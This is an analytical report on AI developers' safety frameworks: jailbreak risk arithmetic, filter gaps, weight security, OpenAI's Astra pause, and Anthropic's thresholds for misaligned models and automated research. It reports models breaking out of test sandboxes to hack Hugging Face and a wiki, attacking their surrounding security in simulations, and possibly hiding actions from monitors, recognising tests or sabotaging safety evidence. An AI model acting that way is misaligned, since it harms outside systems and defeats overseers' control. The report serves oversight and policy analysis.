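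The result shows how much extra time the safeguards cost. Experts supply the other inputs: how many people try each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, how likely they are to succeed after a given time with and without the model, and how much damage a success does. The added risk is then

added harm per year = attempts × damage per success × (average chance of success with the guarded model − average chance without any model)

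To get the chance with the guarded model, the developer shifts the unguarded curve by the time lost to evasion:

chance after (working time + evasion time), guarded = chance after working time, unguarded

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten people a year try to make a weapon, and a success causes $10 billion of damage. An attacker with an unguarded model would ask it five useful questions a day. The red team needs two extra days to get answers to five such questions past the safeguards, so each day's progress now takes three days. At that rate, an attacker gets as far in nine months with the guarded model as in three months with the unguarded one.

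| How long the attacker keeps trying | Attempts per year | Chance without the model | Chance with the unguarded model | Chance with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 1 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.013 | 0.172 | 0.026 |

The one-month attackers have no chance against the guarded model because they make only about ten days' progress, and the method assumes that nobody succeeds in under two weeks. The added harm is:

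unguarded: (0.172 − 0.013) × $10 billion = $1.59 billion per year

guarded: (0.026 − 0.013) × $10 billion = $130 million per year

The safeguards remove about 92% of the added risk. If T were $200 million, the developer could release the model with the safeguards but not without them. Even with the safeguards, the model doubles the expected number of successes, and a developer that reported only the 92% would leave this out.

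The calculation assumes that every batch of questions takes new effort to get past the safeguards, but a universal jailbreak only has to be found once. If an attacker needs a day to find one and can then ask freely, the guarded column becomes almost identical to the unguarded one, and the added harm rises towards $1.59 billion. The safety case therefore also depends on how quickly the developer finds and fixes a jailbreak.

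Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release, searching social media and black markets for jailbreaks as an attacker would. The developer in their example retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold T, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a complete and sudden failure of the safeguards. The risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers needed time to make use of the model's help. This result comes from example settings, and a threat that attackers could carry out in days would leave no time to repair the safeguards.

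The method's other assumptions, that attempts are independent and that the model affects risk only by saving time, are also open to challenge. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of the assumptions are false, call the method a "toy model", and propose choosing cautious values where the truth is unknown. But sufficiently cautious values at every step could make almost any AI model look too dangerous to release. The estimate is probably most useful for comparisons, such as whether faster repairs would reduce risk more than another layer of filtering, and provides weaker support for a claim that a risk is below a particular dollar figure.

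### Eleven months without filters

This kind of testing would have missed the failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. For eleven months, its biological classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors talk with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models.

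The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Two layers that seemed independent therefore failed together, and Anthropic's later checks had nothing to examine. The company had to go back to the raw transcripts and have Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found a few that might have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

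Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Its February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

Raising the rating was reasonable even though the search found no attacker. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. Mowshowitz points to another case, in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. But "very low" and "low" have no published numbers attached, so outsiders can't tell how much the estimate changed.

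In the invented example, suppose that 5% of attackers could reach the model through an unfiltered route for the whole year:

added harm = 0.95 × $130 million + 0.05 × $1.59 billion ≈ $203 million

This exceeds the $200 million limit. One in twenty attackers face no safeguards, so they account for almost 40% of the added harm. As the main filters get stronger, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from routes they don't cover.

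Clymer and colleagues' outline includes the claim that safeguards will stay in place. They support it with the procedures the developer promises to follow and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. The fault at Anthropic arose without an outsider. Months of attacks on the public product would not have exposed it, because the filters there were working. To catch such a fault, a developer would need to list every route to the model and regularly send test requests along each one to confirm that the filters respond.

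### When the same answer helps both sides

Many requests are dual-use, meaning that the same answer can help an attacker or a defender. A flaw in a bank's software is useful to whoever finds it first. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Fable 5's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good users |
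| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Because no filter can perfectly separate harmful requests from safe ones, Anthropic sets its filter to block some requests that are probably safe. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. A developer that reports only its catch rate leaves out how much legitimate work its filter blocks, and a filter that blocked everything would catch 100% of attacks.

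Anthropic tries to block searches for software flaws that only its own model could find and to allow searches for flaws that other models can find too. It allows the second kind because attackers gain little from a capability they already have, while defenders can use it to make repairs. But blocking the first kind also keeps defenders from fixing those flaws before a rival model exposes them. Trusted access partly solves this problem, as it does in biology, but small organisations that need protection may have no security team to apply for it.

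OpenAI argues for fairly broad access because its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. If so, access helps defenders more than attackers, provided the defenders make the repairs. OpenAI thinks this advantage may shrink as models become better at attacking, so the argument needs rechecking with each new model.

Dual use also makes the safety-case calculation harder. Hacking can cause harm in many ways, and a set of test requests may miss some of them. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the easiest harmful tasks, or those closest to ordinary work. They assume that an attacker who can't get help with these tasks won't get help with the rest, but that assumption would need evidence.

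### Models with published weights

Almost none of these layers survive when a developer publishes a model's weights. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can no longer monitor or limit use, close accounts, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Removing the model's refusals is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an early open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Researchers have also removed safety training through a closed model's fine-tuning service, but in that case the developer can detect the attempt and cut off access.

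In the calculation above, evading the safeguards would take only a little time, once, so the guarded model would be about as dangerous as the unguarded one. The developer also couldn't use the month that Clymer and colleagues allow for repairs. It would have to decide, before publishing, whether the risk would stay acceptable under every later modification. Tests of the original model are poor evidence for that, because modified versions may behave differently.

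Open weights also let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, audit them independently and avoid depending on a few companies. Toh and Jain therefore favour open weights for less capable models and oppose them only for models near the frontier. They would give vetted organisations access to those models through a service that keeps records. They want public bodies, rather than developers, to decide which models belong in each tier.

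A developer that wants to publish the weights of a potentially dangerous model has to argue that the model lacks the relevant ability or that society can withstand its misuse. The second argument would enter Clymer and colleagues' calculation through defences outside the model, such as better-protected infrastructure, which reduce the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds or the damage if it does. The developer would have to show that these defences were in place before it published the weights.

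## Safeguards inside the company: weight security and limits during development

Thieves can steal a model's weights even if the developer keeps them private, and a capable model can do damage before it has any customers. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The models were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test. Checks on customers could not have helped because no customer was involved.

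In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its unreleased models had also hacked another organisation's system. An outside testing company's configuration error had let the model reach the internet, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

Safeguards at this stage apply to the company's own staff, computers and experiments. Some protect the model's weights from theft, and others restrict the model's contact with the outside world.

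### What a thief gains

Training a leading model costs far more than running one. RAND (2024), in the report that introduced the five security levels, cites $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost. They also need the model's architecture, the design the weights fit into, but this is easier to steal, and they may be able to work it out from the weights.

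Two facts help a company protect a model's weights. The weights can fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and creates unusual network traffic. Few people who work with a model need to read all the weights, so the company can make staff use an interface that never gives them a copy.

RAND lists 38 methods that could help an attacker reach the weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's software and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have used the vast majority of them. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give someone full remote control of a device. Strong passwords don't stop bribery, so a company has to defend against many kinds of attack at once.

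### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranks its levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, a commercial cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
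| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Very few people with access, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Purpose-built data centres with very limited connections |

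Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND drew up the lists partly from interviews with 32 experts. They largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed more about what states can do, so the measures for the top two levels are less certain. RAND also presents the lists as estimates of the minimum needed. A company could adopt every SL3 measure and still lose its weights to a criminal gang that found a mistake in how the company had set up those measures.

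Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which SL2 rules out.

The same measures may also stop fewer attackers over time. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers who have few resources. If a criminal gang can use a model that finds unknown software flaws, a company may need SL4 measures to stop an attacker it once placed at SL3.

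### Matching a level to a threshold

Developers usually choose a security level by asking who would become more dangerous if they stole the model. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, METR's policy director, writes that in a typical framework the lowest tiers match ordinary commercial practice, SL3 is meant to stop hackers who don't work for a state, and higher levels are meant to stop states. He gives automated AI research as an example of a capability that might call for security against states, because a developer could no longer say what its models might soon be able to do.

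Anthropic's policies follow this pattern. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with the version from July 2026.

| What the model can do | Security required in May 2025 | Security recommended to the industry in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help novices make known weapons | ASL-3, against most thieves who don't work for a state | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
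| Help expert teams with more advanced weapons | ASL-4 expected, but not yet defined | Roughly SL4 |
| Do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 | No threshold at this level |
| Greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, against states | Roughly SL4 |

Under the 2025 policy, if security fell short, Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If these failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

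ASL-3 did not require Anthropic to be able to stop a state that specifically targeted it. The company reasoned that a model at this level would not make such a state much more dangerous, and planned to confirm this with tests. A state that already has weapons experts gains little from advice for novices, but it might steal the model for commercial reasons and then let copies spread to people who would gain more.

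### Why SL5 was out of reach

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, largely because customers expect to reach models over the internet at any hour, so companies can't keep their computers offline. SecurityWeek quotes RAND's conclusion that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible".

The attackers are also hard to study. A leading state can assign a team to one company, develop methods just for that target and use software flaws nobody else knows about. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such operations they knew of had never become public. A company therefore can't tell whether it is safe by checking its defences against known attacks.

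Researchers have since worked out more of what SL5 would involve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings used only to run trained models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and software whose critical parts engineers have checked mathematically. The design requires limited connectivity and fixed software, which might suit a finished model but would be hard to use for research, where staff change the code constantly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first version of a standard that aims to keep data centres productive and easy to update. Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. None of these designs and plans shows that any company has achieved it. Anthropic has promised ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but hasn't promised that they will succeed.

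### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Employees can be harder to stop than outside hackers because the company has already given them access. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and SL3 covers them. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from that standard. It defines them as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

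Anthropic called this a minor revision. The reasons that Anthropic gave amount to this argument:

1. ASL-3 security addresses two threats: novices making weapons, and models that can do an entry-level researcher's work.
2. The weapons threat depends on large numbers of people being able to use an unguarded model.
3. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.
4. Only a fairly small number of employees could steal the weights, so they don't add much risk.
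5. The research threat comes from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft.
6. ASL-3 security therefore doesn't need to stop these employees.

Critics replied that a single theft could give large numbers of people an unguarded model. An employee with no interest in weapons might steal the weights because they are valuable, and copies might then spread. If few employees could steal the weights, a theft is less likely but no less damaging. A developer also can't recall weights once they are public, whereas it can fix a jailbreak.

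The critics also rejected the claim about research, because a less careful company or a hostile state could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI development. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models far more capable than Claude Opus 4.

Another objection was that hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promised strong protection against organised criminals, but a company that isn't prepared for theft by its own well-placed staff may not be prepared for a gang using one of those employees' logins. RAND likewise notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees.

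Anthropic did keep some controls on these employees. As Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes, anyone who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second (both invented numbers):

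2,000,000 megabytes / 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

That would give the security team more than three weeks to notice the theft. In May 2025 the limits were still preliminary, and Anthropic said only that it expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult.

The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic could not meet its original standard. Outsiders could not check, and the company may have had temporary measures that met it. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a threat from novices over a short period, when jailbreaks are easy to find and the stolen model would soon be obsolete. It weakens as the company's classifiers improve, because an unguarded copy is more useful to a thief when jailbreaks are rare.

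By July 2026 Anthropic was recommending much stricter safeguards against insiders for models that reach its threshold for automated AI research. It said developers should make sure that even malicious employees with the most access, including the chief executive, can't use the model to cause a catastrophe. One insider with such a model might be enough to cause one, so this threat model doesn't depend on large numbers of novices.

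### The Astra case

OpenAI applied safeguards during development on a larger scale in August 2026. It had found signs that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks on them without human help
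- devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI was already tightening its security. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. In the first week of August, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

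On 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it published this conclusion the next day. It paused all internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI also said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier work, a step that Meta's incident shows was needed.

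On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and learns from rewards, often while running code and using tools. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting for more secure systems. It moved safety research to those systems first. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

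The new monitoring system quickly checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A fast model could do a lot of damage in an hour, so it must stay isolated in the meantime.

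OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra took control of the target program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

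Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system, so the evidence is weaker that Astra can do this in "many" critical systems, as the definition requires. OpenAI also didn't say which of the two conditions Astra had met. It seems to have applied its definition cautiously, which is sensible for a model this capable.

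### Which threat each safeguard answers

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm through hacking. Malicious people could use it, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Unauthorised actions could happen during development as well as after release. Malicious people could also get the model by stealing its weights.

| Safeguard | Threat it answers |
|---|---|
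| Encrypted weights and tighter access to them | Theft of the model |
| Sandboxes, which seal off the code a model writes and runs | The model, or an attacker who has tampered with its output, damaging other systems |
| Network controls | The model reaching the internet or other company systems after one barrier fails |
| Monitoring that staff or software can use to stop a task | Unauthorised actions by the model, in training or in customers' hands |
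| An alignment test that a model must pass before staff use it | A model with harmful tendencies working inside the company |
| Refusal training and classifiers | Malicious users |
| Restricted access to the strongest cyber functions | Malicious users who get past the other safeguards |

Monitoring can fail, because a capable model may be able to hide what it is doing from the systems that watch it.

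OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). Inside the company, OpenAI had let staff use Astra as a coding agent only after the alignment tests and an initial period of restricted use (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

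To learn whether Astra would repeat what happened at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a simulation from ExploitGym's hardest tasks in which a model could try to solve its task or attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. On 9 September, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

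OpenAI also tested the safeguards its public products used in July, and believes they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident if they had been on. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards for those models but failed to use them during testing. Developers often turn off safeguards to measure a model's dangerous capabilities, so they need strong isolation most during those tests.

### What the threshold changed

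The Astra case is good evidence that an if-then commitment can slow a company down. OpenAI paused work on a valuable model 25 days before it was confident that the model had crossed the threshold. Painter had predicted in 2025 that safety and security work "could actually become the rate-limiting step" in developing more advanced models, as it did for part of August.

It is harder to say how much of the delay the threshold caused. In August, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. In September, it said the two-week training pause came after the incident and was meant to secure the training systems. But according to Fortune, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI might have paused training after such an embarrassing failure even without a framework.

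Some changes can be traced to the threshold more confidently. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever it trained or tested its most capable models with tools. On 7 August, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools because Astra might be Critical. It also paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. Without the threshold, OpenAI would have had less reason to treat Astra more strictly than models that had broken into another company.

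The Critical threshold did not prevent the Hugging Face incident because none of the models that carried out the attack had been rated Critical. Astra was the first model to which OpenAI gave that rating. A model can cause real damage below the level at which its developer promises to stop, particularly when the safeguards for that lower level are off. Waiting until a model reached Critical capability to isolate test systems would have been too late to prevent this attack.

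The case also doesn't show that Astra's safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI had no written standard for Critical models, so it decided for itself when to resume development and release the model. It described the remaining risk in the same words it used for the less capable GPT-5.6 models. Outsiders can see that development slowed but can't check whether it slowed for long enough.

Outsiders may not hear about every failure. Days after the release, Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. That incident sounds less serious than the one at Hugging Face, but leaving it out makes OpenAI's account a less complete record of how its models behave during development.

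The pause also caused OpenAI fairly little disruption. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, and by then it had restarted its largest training run. It never had to choose between breaking its framework and accepting a delay of a year or more. It might face that choice if a future model needed safeguards that nobody knew how to build.

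## Thresholds for misaligned models and automated AI research

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not met the company's threshold for automated AI research. The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

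The thresholds for weapons and hacking mostly concern people who want to use a model to do harm. Anthropic has two more thresholds, one for harm from the model itself and one for harm from the speed of research.

### No attacker to block

A developer can filter a novice's questions, close the account and protect the model's weights from theft. But a misaligned model working inside the company already has legitimate access and doesn't go through the public product. Automated AI research could also create new dangers faster than anyone can test for them, even if every person and model in the company is doing what the company asked.

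The evidence also becomes less reliable, because models help write the code, run the tests and analyse the results that inform a developer's judgement, and a misaligned model could distort them. For developers past its automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence and a careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated much of that evidence. Its August Risk Report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude. A model may well catch errors that people missed, but its approval is weak evidence that it is trustworthy.

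Finally, a model may cause harm through its successors. In Anthropic's threat model, a model that staff use throughout an AI company could manipulate how the company trains and deploys later models, as well as the evidence of their safety. The harm might appear only when a more capable successor acts, perhaps after the company has retired the original model. A developer therefore can't rely on noticing a small incident and correcting its cause.

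### Misaligned models in high-stakes settings

A model reaches the misalignment threshold only if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could, deliberately or inadvertently, carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

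Reliance and access depend on how people use the model, so the same model could be past the threshold in a company that lets it run experiments and below it in one that only uses it to draft letters. A developer could also bring a model back below the threshold by taking away its access, but this wouldn't work for a threshold based on the model's knowledge of pathogens.

Anthropic recommends that a developer past this threshold make a strong argument that its AI systems will not commit such sabotage. At first, the developer may need to show little more than that the model isn't capable of it. Later, the developer will probably have to review and monitor the models' work, limit what they can access, and present evidence about their abilities and tendency to deceive. Anthropic promises to report on all of these. It expects to meet its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will, partly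 because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

In the August report, Anthropic's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.
2. The misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects everything a model does, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations will probably do little harm.
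5. If a model is misaligned after all, other safeguards may still prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic is less confident about the last step in the worst case, where the misalignment is unknown and affects everything the model does. It thinks safeguards would then be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" if it knew about the misalignment or if the misalignment appeared only in certain situations. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third step, which Anthropic supports with its experience of earlier models, experiments in deliberately training misaligned ones, a review of how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests.

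Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. These could easily occur together, because a model with strong hidden capabilities would be best able to recognise a test and behave well in it. The first and third steps might therefore fail at the same time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company had previously rated it very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

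METR researchers checked the argument using only the internal version of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed the review to appear without redactions. Reviewers with this level of access can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but they are unlikely to find evidence that the company left out.

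### Two ways to reach the automated-research threshold

The second threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which it can measure more easily and which probably suits current models best.

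Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two situations. One is full substitution, in which its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
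- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power for training grows threefold and better methods get three times as much out of each unit of it:

baseline: 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year

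doubled progress: 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year

The second figure is 81, not 18, because growth compounds. "Double the rate" means two years' progress in one, and two years of ninefold annual growth give 9 × 9 = 81.

### Why doubling researchers' output is not enough

Researchers mainly improve methods, while the growth in computing power depends on money and chips. If computing power still grows threefold, better methods have to supply the rest:

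81 / 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

That is three years' worth of better methods in one year, so the improvement of methods has to run at triple speed.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and faster thinking doesn't provide more of those. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In this model, the pace at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. If AI only doubled researchers' output, the result would be much smaller:

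pace of better methods: √2 ≈ 1.4 times the old pace

growth from better methods: 3^1.4 ≈ 4.7 times in a year

total growth: 3 × 4.7 ≈ 14 times in a year

Fourteenfold growth is about 1.2 times the baseline rate of progress, far short of double.

Cotra estimates that AI must multiply labour by four to nine to double the pace of overall progress at first, and perhaps by ten to keep it doubled, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure is close to Cotra's, but it only weakly supports Cotra's estimate, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and has found in earlier research that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their own work.

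### Why Anthropic revised the definition twice

In April 2026 Anthropic changed how it would judge whether the threshold had been met. It said the update was mostly clarification but included some substantive changes, meant to bring the test closer to its original intent.

In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. Suppose good ideas became so scarce that progress without AI would fall from 9-fold a year to 3-fold. If AI kept it at 9-fold, AI would have doubled the rate, because two years of 3-fold progress would fit into one (3 × 3 = 9), but the company would be moving no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the steady trend might continue. It wants the threshold to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up AI research,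 the research produces better AI, and progress keeps accelerating.

This is a reasonable choice for a threshold about speed. But a company in the steady case would still depend on AI for much of its research, so the misalignment threshold would have to cover the resulting risk of sabotage. Anthropic concedes that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require lighter safeguards might make sense.

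### METR's review of the February report

The dispute about whether Anthropic was near the threshold began with its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Most of its tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

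METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. In the employee survey, the lowest probability available was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that it would help rule the capability in or out, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

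Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR noted in the original version of its review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It dropped this point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct this in its public report.

METR's more fundamental objection was that AI could be dangerous without fully automating research. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

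The reviewers still agreed that the risk was very low, based on METR's own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that it had automated a field of research. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, but a method this weak could easily give the wrong answer for a more capable model.

### From testing models to measuring speed

METR's own tests soon had a similar problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. Axios reported that in August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no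 longer registered improvements.

If tests can't show how capable a model is, a developer can still measure how quickly its models are improving. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

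In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The public wording was literally consistent with 1.97, but it gave readers the impression of a wider margin.

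METR had much better access this time. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training progress and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

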